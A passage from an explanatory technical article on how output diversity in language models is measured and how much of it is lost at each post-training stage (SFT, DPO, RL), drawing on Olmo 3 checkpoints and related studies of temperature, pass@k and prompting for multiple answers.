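The remaining measures need only a sample of $K$ answers. The simplest, called Distinct, takes all the n-grams (runs of $n$ tokens) in the sample and divides the number of different ones by the total. Longer texts reuse more words, so this ratio falls as answers get longer. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposes a correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD):

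$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right]}$$

The score divides $U$, the number of different n-grams, by the number of different items that $T$ random draws from a vocabulary of size $V$ would produce on average, where $T$ is the total number of n-grams. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, average the score over n-grams of one to five tokens and cap it at 1.

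The correction is substantial only when $T$ is comparable to $V$. Sixteen answers of 625 tokens each contain 10,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is 9,516, so EAD is only 5 per cent higher than the plain ratio. Length can still affect the score, because real text repeats words like "the" much more often than random draws would.

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$, the average distance between answers is

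$$D_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

This measure is 0 when all the answers have the same embedding and 1 when their embeddings are unrelated. It can miss disagreement because embeddings often reflect the topic more than the position taken. For example, the embeddings of "taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall" may be close together.

A contradiction score is meant to detect exactly that difference. It relies on an inference classifier, a network that reads two sentences and estimates the probability that one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication, in both directions, and average the two results. If $\bar{s}$ is the mean of these values over all the pairs, the contradiction score is

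$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1 - \bar{s}$$

The contradiction score is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they have no logical connection, and above 1 when they mostly contradict one another. Because the classifier was trained on single sentences, the method compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can therefore seem unrelated. A high score is also hard to interpret. On PRISM, a set of value-laden questions, one post-trained model had a low embedding distance of 0.09 but a contradiction score of 1.04. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the model took several positions or was incoherent.

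Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turn similarities between answers into an effective number. Put the similarity of every pair of answers into a $K \times K$ table, with 1 for each answer compared with itself, and divide the table by $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result add up to 1, and they take the place of the probabilities in the entropy formula:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

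The Vendi score is 1 when all $K$ answers are identical and $K$ when they have no similarity. The user chooses the similarity function. If it is 1 for answers of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the score equals $e^H$ for the proportions in the sample. If it is the cosine between embeddings, the score has the same weaknesses as $D_{\text{emb}}$, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders and recommends orders of 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for finding duplicates.

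Sixteen answers to a question about the best way to reduce income inequality might all make the same proposal in different words, such as "raise the minimum wage", "make employers pay more per hour" and "lift the legal floor on pay". If they contain 96 words, 80 of them different, EAD for single words is 0.83, which is high. But sorting the answers by what they recommend gives only one kind, so the effective number is 1. If every pair has a cosine of 0.98, the Vendi score is 1.15, also close to 1. At a cosine of 0.90 it is already 1.76, so a Vendi score near 2 does not show that the answers contain two different proposals.

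Real measurements also disagree in this way. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training raised EAD from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each answer rather than greater differences between answers, because base models tend to repeat themselves within an answer, which also lowers EAD.

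### One prompt or many

All these measures score the variety among answers to one prompt, and researchers then average the scores over many prompts. They measure variety across prompts separately, by taking one answer to each of many prompts and scoring that set.

A model at temperature 0 has no variety within a prompt, but its answers to a thousand different questions may have little in common. The OpenAI model with the wedding stories had little variety across prompts, even if its stories from a single opening differed a lot. Someone who asks for ten ideas needs variety within a prompt. A teacher reading thirty essays on thirty different subjects would notice a lack of variety across prompts.

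### Less varied than what?

Suppose that on a question with four possible answers, a base model gives each 25 per cent of the time, people split 70, 10, 10 and 10, and a post-trained model splits 55, 15, 15 and 15. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare such distributions by the chance that two independent answers match:

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{target})}$$

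A ratio above 1 means that the model is less varied than the target. In the example, $C$ is 0.25 for the base model, 0.52 for people and 0.37 for the post-trained model. The post-trained model is less varied than its base, with a ratio of 1.48, but more varied than people, with a ratio of 0.71. A developer may also have stated a target, such as giving one approved answer every time. In that case $C$ should be 1, and the post-trained model is much too varied.

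Skobelev and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B's answers were less varied than people's on survey questions but more varied on programming problems. For the survey questions, they gave four small instruction-tuned models a description of a demographic group and compared the models' answers with those of real respondents. Qwen3.5-4B was one of three models with median ratios between about 1.6 and 2.9, which indicate less variety than people. The programming comparison used a similarity score based on the structure of the code. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problems, whereas the model's programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the model's extra variety may consist of mistakes.

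A model can have a ratio of exactly 1 and still represent people poorly. If 97 per cent of people choose one answer and the model chooses a different one 97 per cent of the time, the model's answers are as varied as people's but rarely match them.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the measurement. If a model stands in for survey respondents, its answers should be as varied as people's. To isolate the effect of preference training, we have to compare the model with the checkpoint (the saved version) from just before that stage, because comparing a finished chatbot with its base model also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

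### What spoils a before-and-after comparison

Chat models normally receive each request inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply should begin. Base models usually receive plain text. A comparison that follows both conventions therefore changes the format as well as the weights. Yang and colleagues applied templates to their post-trained models, so the difference in branching factor they report may partly reflect the template.

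In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of format by giving five instruction-tuned models the same tasks both with the full template and as a bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. Fifteen of those combinations were scored by the entropy of topics or titles, and some of those scores are above 1, which is impossible under the stated formula. But the bare instruction also produced more varied answers in 29 of the 30 combinations scored by embedding distance. Replacing the template's markers with plain "user" and "assistant" labels recovered only part of the variety.

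Removing the template can also make a model perform worse. In a small Llama model that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned, it lowered the score on school maths problems from 39 to 24 per cent, and on a test of following instructions from 31 to 16 per cent. The base model scored 26 and 18 per cent, so without the template the fine-tuned model did about as badly as its base. Some of the added variety may therefore come from answers that don't do what the user asked.

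Sampling settings can remove rare answers before anyone measures them. Many programs use a setting called top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. If a single token decides between the lopsided model's four answers, a top-p of 0.9 removes all three rare ones, and the effective number falls from 1.18 to exactly 1. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model. These settings lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11 per cent on average and its EAD by 18 per cent, compared with its recommended settings. Both drops are fairly small compared with the changes from training that the researchers report.

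Length affects the branching factor as well as the n-gram counts. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor often falls as a response goes on, so a model that writes longer answers can get a lower average even if it starts out just as varied. Karouzos and colleagues argue that length does not explain their results, because maths answers averaging 137 words had an embedding distance of 0.13, while answers averaging 142 words on a test of common misconceptions had 0.26. But this compares different tasks, with all the models averaged together, so it doesn't show whether length matters when two models do the same task.

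The result also depends on who or what sorts the answers. Yun and colleagues had GPT-4o label the topics of generated news. If sixteen headlines are all labelled "science", the effective number is 1, but if the same headlines are split evenly between astronomy, medicine, physics and climate, it is 4. Distances between answers similarly depend on the embedding model. Yun and colleagues used a different one from Karouzos and colleagues, so a distance of 0.2 need not mean the same thing in both papers.

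Finally, wrong answers can raise a model's measured variety. A model that solves a maths problem eight times and gets it wrong in eight different ways will usually look more varied than one that solves it sixteen times. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute embedding distance twice, once for all answers and once for correct answers only. For the base model on a set of programming problems, the distance drops from 0.41 to 0.12 when wrong answers are excluded. The second calculation requires at least two correct answers to a problem, so a weak model's score comes mostly from easy problems. A fairer comparison would use only the problems that both models solved at least twice.

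To measure how a training stage changes variety, a tester should compare the checkpoints from immediately before and after it, giving both the same prompts in the same format. The tester should draw the same number of answers from each at the same temperature and top-p, compare answers of similar length, discard invalid ones by the same rule, and score the rest with the same embedding model and judge. Because no format or temperature is neutral, the tester should also repeat the comparison with and without the template and at several temperatures. A difference in variety that appears under only one combination may come from the setup rather than the training.

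## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training?

Few developers publish checkpoints from between training stages, but the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3, a family of open models. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks from each of 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. The tasks included school maths, programming, news summaries, stories and questions about values.

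The average embedding distance between the base model's answers to a prompt was 0.32. By the end of post-training, it had fallen to 0.12 in one line of models and 0.11 in another. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different meanings, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 out of a maximum of 16.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The developers call the two lines Think and Instruct. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards for answers that can be checked, such as the solution to a maths problem. DPO is the only preference training in either line. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL.

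The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened before preference training began. DPO removed much more variety in the Instruct line, but the amount differed greatly between tasks. The loss from DPO was 63 points on questions about what a program will output and 53 points on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, but only 9 points on stories and 11 on PRISM, a set of value-laden questions. SFT had already removed 49 points on stories and 65 on PRISM. SFT therefore accounted for most of the loss on tasks with no single right answer, where a narrow default is most worrying, even in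 the line where DPO had its largest overall effect.

The RL-Zero figure is weak evidence that RL barely reduces variety, because these models had learned little, and a model that behaves much like its base will naturally be about as varied. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the finished Think model. When GPT-4.1-mini compared their stories with the base model's, it chose theirs about half the time.

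One longer RL-Zero run, trained on programming, raised the model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from under 2 per cent to 66 per cent. The embedding distance between its answers stayed slightly above the base model's. But the distance between its correct programs was only 0.07, so most of that variety came from pairs in which at least one program failed.

### Why the data matters as well as the method

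Think's SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steeper drop in variety in the Think line to this difference, since SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, including their lack of variety.

The best evidence for their explanation is that Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, rather than from the base model, and raised variety from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level. The same method therefore reduced variety with one set of examples and increased it with another. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the embedding distance rose from 0.119 to 0.327, close to the base model's 0.353. On PRISM it rose only from 0.100 to 0.141, against a base value of 0.408. On WildBench,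 a collection of real user requests, it fell further.

This recovery is also relevant to whether narrow training destroys the alternatives. Ordinary fine-tuning brought variety back on at least some tasks, but it took about 2 million examples, which may have taught the model new ways of answering rather than restoring access to the old ones.

Some of the recovered variety came from poor summaries. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the model's summary to the reference 97 per cent of the time after Think's SFT, but only 20 per cent of the time after Instruct's. DPO then raised Instruct's rate to 95 per cent, while the embedding distance fell from 0.223 to 0.075. Much of the variety that DPO removed from Instruct presumably came from bad summaries.

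The two lines lost variety in different ways but ended with similar amounts of it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when and how sharply variety falls, but not how low it ends up. Two lines that share a base model, an SFT stage and an RL method are limited evidence for this. The researchers also suggest that DPO removed less variety from Think because little was left. This is plausible, but the two lines also used different preference pairs, so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

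### Does writing out the reasoning narrow the answers?

The chain of thought, which is the reasoning a Think model writes before it answers, may also reduce variety. If the reasoning always reaches the same conclusion, the answers will be alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model answered immediately. They report that this restored no variety, and conclude that the loss is in the model's weights, not the reasoning format.

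Their figures support this for most tasks. The embedding distance went from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM and hardly moved on GSM8K. But it rose substantially on all three summarisation tasks. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It went from 0.091 to 0.220 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and from 0.092 to 0.167 on BBC articles.

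The summaries also got worse. The share the judge preferred to the reference fell from 38 to 13 per cent on TL;DR and from 98 to 50 per cent on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. So removing the reasoning can bring back variety, but on this evidence the answers are worse. It is also an unusual intervention for these models, which were trained to reason first.

### Wrong answers removed and correct answers narrowed

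Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, and losing that is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues computed separate distances between correct answers for six tasks with checkable answers, which give an idea of how much of the loss this explains. If the distance falls as much among correct answers as among all answers, the model has fewer ways of answering correctly.

The table applies this to the base model and the finished Instruct model, using their figures. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

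| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
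| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the loss of variety was a real narrowing among correct answers. For the Think model, the share of the loss due to this narrowing was similar or slightly higher on those five tasks. Karouzos and colleagues state somewhat lower shares in their text, and a much lower one for MBPP, at 38 per cent. That figure is the share of the loss that disappears when wrong answers are excluded, so they seem to have swapped it with the share that remains.

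The loss of variety looks clearly harmless on HumanEval, but that figure rests on few problems. The base model solved only 14 per cent of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the distance between its correct answers comes from at most 23 problems, presumably the easiest. A comparison of program structure also suggests that the loss on HumanEval is harmless, because the structural distance between correct programs was 0.59 for both the base model and the Instruct model. On MBPP, that distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for the Instruct model.

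Nobody can make this split for stories or questions about values, because they have no answer key. On the story prompts, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, while GPT-4.1-mini chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Each story was apparently better, but someone who read several would notice that they were similar. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the measures also don't show which perspectives disappeared from the answers to value-laden questions. A model could lose variety by dropping a viewpoint or by expressing every viewpoint in the same tone.

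### The narrowing starts with the first words

Yang and colleagues studied the same change one token at a time, comparing base models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with the finished chat versions, both at a temperature of 1. Post-training cut the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. At the beginning of a response it could fall tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than the model's size, generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

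The gap depends heavily on the task and the sampling settings. On science and maths questions, with worked examples in the prompt and a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the chat version. But when Yang and colleagues made sampling more random, by raising the temperature to 1.0 and turning off top-p, the base model's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, while the chat model's fell only from 78.5 to 75.9.

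After post-training, correct answers withstood more sampling noise, which directly measures a larger basin for one kind of disturbance and one kind of behaviour. The advantage was smaller at 8 billion parameters, where the base model dropped from 54.0 to 37.0 per cent and the chat model from 63.0 to 50.5.

The branching factor also falls over the course of a response in base models, so some of the concentration does not come from post-training. Yang and colleagues replaced a model's partial response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again, in both base and chat models. It stayed lower in the chat models and fell again at its own rate. This resembles the return to an attractor that janus described, but the branching factor measures only how many continuations are plausible, so the text may not have returned to the same subject or conclusion.

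Another experiment tested whether a few assistant-like words are enough to narrow the range of a base model's answers. The base model Llama 3 70B responded to general requests. Whenever its most likely next word had a low probability, the much smaller chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word, and the base model continued. Most of these insertions came early in the answer, and the branching factor fell.

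Yang and colleagues infer that a base model's continuations already vary little after certain openings, such as "Sure", and that post-training mainly makes those openings more likely. If so, the default is narrow largely because the model nearly always opens the same way, and a different opening might still lead to a different kind of response. The alternatives would then be rare but not especially hard to reach.

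The experiment only partly supports this. It inserted the chat model's words exactly where the base model was least certain, so some of the fall may come from removing the widest choices rather than from the effect of an assistant-like opening. Inserting words from another base model at the same points would separate the two effects. Testing whether the alternatives are still within reach after post-training would require the reverse experiment, inserting a base model's words into a chat model's answer.

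### When being predictable is itself a failure

Some tasks require variety. In rock-paper-scissors, no single move is wrong, but a player who chooses rock 80 per cent of the time will lose to anyone who notices. Besides asking for random numbers, West and Potts had models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek. Base models did better than their post-trained versions, which were almost fully predictable in some states of the game. The removal of errors can't explain this loss of variety, because being predictable is itself an error in these games.

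In creative writing, too, the post-trained models tended towards pleasant writing rather than originality. Among the models West and Potts tested, those with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks. This correlation can't show that one skill displaced the other, but it suggests that developers who choose models by benchmark scores will tend to select the more predictable ones.

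### Sameness between models

The comparisons so far have been between answers from the same model. Variety between models is a separate matter, because two models could each give ten different answers and both give the same ten. People who switch to another company's model for a fresh idea need this second kind of variety.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim of such sameness in *Artificial Hivemind*, reporting that post-trained models of many families and sizes give similar answers to open-ended requests. Their leading example was a request for a metaphor involving time, and they described the models' responses as falling into two clusters. They saw this similarity as a long-term threat to human creativity and called for solutions in training.

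Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this reading. They labelled each response by what it compares time to, and neither the labels nor several forms of cluster analysis supported a division into two clusters.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will be more similar to each other than to a recipe, whoever writes them, so much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. They accept that some effect remains and leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity, which weakens the case that only new training can help.

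The objection to the baseline is strong. A better comparison would be with different people's answers to the same request, as in the work of Skobelev and colleagues. Even confirming that finished models are similar would not show why, because models from different companies also share much of their pretraining text, and some learn from one another's outputs.

### Training that moves variety towards a target

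Skobelev and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably narrow a model. They explain mathematically why it can err in either direction. Let $p$ be the target distribution of answers to a prompt and $q$ the distribution of a model fitted to a sample from it, with $C$ again the chance that two answers match. If $b$ is the average error of $q$ over many repeated fits, then

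$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q) + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b$$

$\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q)$ measures how much the model varies from one fit to the next. It is never negative, so this noise alone can look like collapse. For example, if people split evenly between two answers, and half of the fitted models split 70/30 and the other half 30/70, the average model is exactly right. But two answers from any one model match 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for people. $2\,p \cdot b$ is the only term that can be negative. This happens when the fits tend to give too little probability to the most common answers, and it can make the model more varied than its target.

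Both kinds of error shrink as the fit improves, because

$$|C(q) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

Once training has reduced the divergence to 0.01, for example, the chance of a match can be off by at most 0.1.

They then fine-tuned the four small models from their survey comparison, three of which had been less varied than people, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio of $C(q)$ to $C(p)$ was within 10 per cent of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on very few examples could move the ratio further from 1. For Qwen3.5-2B, which had started closest to the human level, it rose to 2.22 on one survey before it fell back towards 1. On programming problems, two models started more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and all four moved towards the human level.

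In this experiment, a few thousand examples were enough to make the human spread of answers accessible, so a narrow default on survey questions can be easy to undo with further training. But the experiment used SFT on answers from many different people, and a typical assistant's SFT data isn't meant to reproduce the spread of human opinion. The experiment also didn't test preference training.

### More good answers to choose from

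A user looking for ideas may not care about variety among bad answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) adjusted diversity for quality in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, preference-tuned models kept more diversity among their high-quality outputs.

This seems to contradict the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3, but both can be true. Suppose a base model gives 16 different answers, of which 3 are good, and a preference-trained model gives 14 good answers of 5 kinds. The base model's good answers differ more from one another on average, but the trained model gives more kinds of good answer. The number of kinds is probably more relevant to somebody who draws several answers and keeps the best, while the average difference is more relevant to whether a model has come to rely on one approach.

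### How much is due to preference training?

Researchers disagree about which stage causes the loss. Karouzos and colleagues list earlier papers that traced it to DPO in storytelling, to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning. Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. Yang and colleagues measured branching factors on story prompts for OLMo 2, the previous generation of Olmo, and for a set of public checkpoints from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects. Their results are in the table beside those from Olmo 3.

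| Models | Measure | Change at SFT | Change at preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Embedding distance | −62 points | −4 points |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Embedding distance | −38 points | −23 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% |
| RLHFlow and OpenRLHF | Branching factor | 4.05 → 2.35 | 2.35 → 2.17 |

Preference training accounts for about 6 per cent of the combined loss of variety in the Think line, about 10 per cent in the RLHFlow checkpoints, 38 per cent in the Instruct line and more than half in OLMo 2 13B. In the RLHFlow checkpoints, DPO and PPO gave the same final figure. An iterative form of DPO, which repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs, preserved some of the variety that the other two methods lost.

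These shares could understate the effect of preference training. It comes after SFT, so it can only narrow the variety that SFT has left, and none of these comparisons applied it directly to a base model. The SFT examples also often come from other chat models. The GPT models that supplied some of Instruct's examples had gone through RLHF, so a model trained on their outputs may pick up narrow habits that came from their preference training. Those habits would then be counted as an effect of SFT.

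The shares could also overstate the harm, because DPO sometimes removes bad answers along with unusual ones, as it seems to have done with the news summaries.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early controlled study, avoids some of these problems by comparing RLHF directly with SFT. It found that models trained with RLHF handled inputs unlike their training data better than SFT models did. Skobelev and colleagues summarise the study as finding that RLHF with PPO reduced variety in summarisation, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. West and Potts's random-number test also suggests that training after SFT reduces variety further, since the version of Llama 3.1 with SFT alone favoured 7 less than the versions with further training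 did.

Preference training may also narrow answers even when raters judge carefully. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to favour the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. Training on these preferences therefore rewards responses for being typical.

Preference training reduces variety in most of the models measured, by about 4 to 25 per cent of the base model's variety. SFT usually removes more, so a comparison between a base model and a finished chatbot, the kind most often cited against RLHF, can overstate the effect of preference training several times over.

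## Can drawing more samples recover the rarer answers?

A user who gets the usual answer can ask again. If a model gives a certain answer with probability $p$, and its responses are independent, the chance of missing that answer $k$ times in a row is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of getting it at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An answer with a probability of 50 per cent has a 97 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 5 responses. A rare answer with probability $p$ needs roughly $3/p$ responses for a 95 per cent chance of appearing. In the 60/40 example, training with a β of 0.1 cut the second answer to 1.7 per cent, so it needs about 175 responses. With a β of 0.05, the same answer falls to 0.03 per cent and needs about 10,000. For someone who can only sample, the number of responses needed directly measures how accessible an answer is.

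In maths and programming, where a program can check each response, researchers call the chance of at least one correct response in $k$ tries pass@k, and average it over many problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. Draw $n$ responses to a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

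The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses picked without replacement from the $n$ are all wrong. Putting $c/n$ into the first formula instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75 per cent, and a tester draws two responses. The tester gets none, one or two correct with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. The first formula gives 0, 75 or 100 per cent in these cases, which averages 62.5. The estimator gives 0, 100 or 100, which averages 75.

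An estimate of zero doesn't mean the probability is zero. A model that solves a problem 1.2 per cent of the time will fail 256 times in a row in about one test out of twenty.

### Why a higher temperature does not undo the training

Raising the temperature makes rare answers more common in every draw, so it looks like a way to lower the price. But it isn't the inverse of preference training. If we could apply a temperature $T$ to whole responses, the optimum of RLHF would become

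$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/T} \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta T}\right)$$

A higher $T$ weakens the effect of the reward, as the user wants, but it also flattens $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the starting model's probabilities, which kept nonsense rare. Undoing the training would require dividing the trained model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ unchanged.

Suppose the choice in the 60/40 example depends on one token, and the vocabulary also contains 50,000 nonsense tokens, each a hundred-millionth as likely as the first answer.

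| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 5.2% | 18% |
| 2 | 16% | 2.1% | 82% |

The second answer had a probability of 50 per cent before training. After training, no temperature raises its probability much above 5 per cent, and the probability falls again past a temperature of about 1.5.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, distinguish precision, the share of a model's output that is acceptable, from recall, the share of all acceptable outputs that the model covers. They prove that in a simplified case, recall typically rises with temperature at first and then declines, because only a tiny part of the vocabulary is acceptable at most positions. They estimate that on programming problems, under 0.1 per cent of the vocabulary accounts for 90 per cent of the probability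 of the next token.

They then varied the temperature of Llama 3.1 models from 0.2 to 2 on 165 contest programming problems, using pass@100 minus pass@1 as a stand-in for recall. As the temperature rose, recall improved little or not at all before it fell. Higher temperatures tend to lower pass@1, which would inflate this measure, so the lack of a gain is good evidence that raising the temperature does not fix low recall. A different training loss worked better, raising a small Olmo model's recall on story writing from 8.9 to 12.6 per cent with almost no change in precision.

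More recent tests have found larger gains from raising the temperature moderately. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model with four tries per problem solved 42 hard programming problems at a temperature of 0.85, 64 at 1.5 and 34 at 2.5. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that a base model solved the most problems on a programming test at a temperature of 2.6. Even at that temperature, its correct programs varied less in structure than those of a version fine-tuned for variety (0.175 against 0.264). A higher temperature can therefore produce more correct solutions without adding many new kinds.

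Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, looked at which tokens a higher temperature promotes. When they asked a Llama model to name a random US state, the tokens that lead to a valid answer, even the rare ones, all ranked above the rest. Someone who knew how many valid tokens there were at each step could cut off everything below them and raise the temperature until every state came up equally often. But in stories, acceptable and unacceptable tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, so no cut-off could separate them.

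None of those tests isolates preference training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) comes closer, because it applied DPO, SFT and GRPO to the same pool of survey respondents. DPO greatly reduced the spread of the simulated answers, while the other two barely changed it. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 didn't restore the spread in either DPO model tested. However, a temperature of 1 only samples from the model's own probabilities, so this experiment doesn't show what higher temperatures would do.

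### Asking for several answers in one reply

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both responses had the same score for correctness. The response that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher score for helpfulness. They express this by adding a term to the reward:

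$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The fitted α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both well above zero. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among equally good answers, training now raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. If α equals β, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. This could explain why post-training strengthened the base model's preference for the number 7, when equal rewards should have left it unchanged. The size of the effect is uncertain. We can't directly combine 0.57 with a typical β, because the fit used the average log-probability per token and the raters' own scale.

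This part of the narrowing does act like a lower sampling temperature. Raising the temperature could in principle reverse it among equally good answers, but would also make bad answers more likely.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a prompt that asks the model for, say, five responses, each with a probability, sampled from the full range of possible responses or from the unlikely end of it. They reason that a request for one joke most typically gets a stock joke, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. In their example, three ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" each produced one about a woman named Elara who had vanished from a man's bed. The new prompt produced stories about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

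Across poems, stories and jokes, embedding distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with the method as with a direct request. The most informative test compared poems from successive training stages of Tülu 3 70B. The base model's diversity score was 45.4 per cent. With direct requests, it fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With the new prompt, it stayed at about 30 per cent across the stages.

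A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model must still have been able to produce the extra variety after DPO. This is strong evidence that much of the variety missing from the default was still accessible, and with far less work than drawing hundreds of samples. It doesn't show that the recovered poems were the ones the base model would have written, since two sets can be equally varied and have nothing in common.

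Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, requests for five jokes scored 2.93, and asking for probabilities as well raised this only to 3.01. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the corresponding scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared requests for many answers to simple questions, with and without probabilities. At 100 answers, asking for probabilities raised the share of valid answers covered from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent for a small Llama model, but lowered it from 92.8 to 87.2 per cent for GPT-4o.

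A model can also avoid repeating itself within a list, as it did in West and Potts's runs of ten random numbers, but not across separate samples. A list can therefore show that the model has many answers available without showing that it could produce them in realistic proportions.

### Do base models solve more problems in the end?

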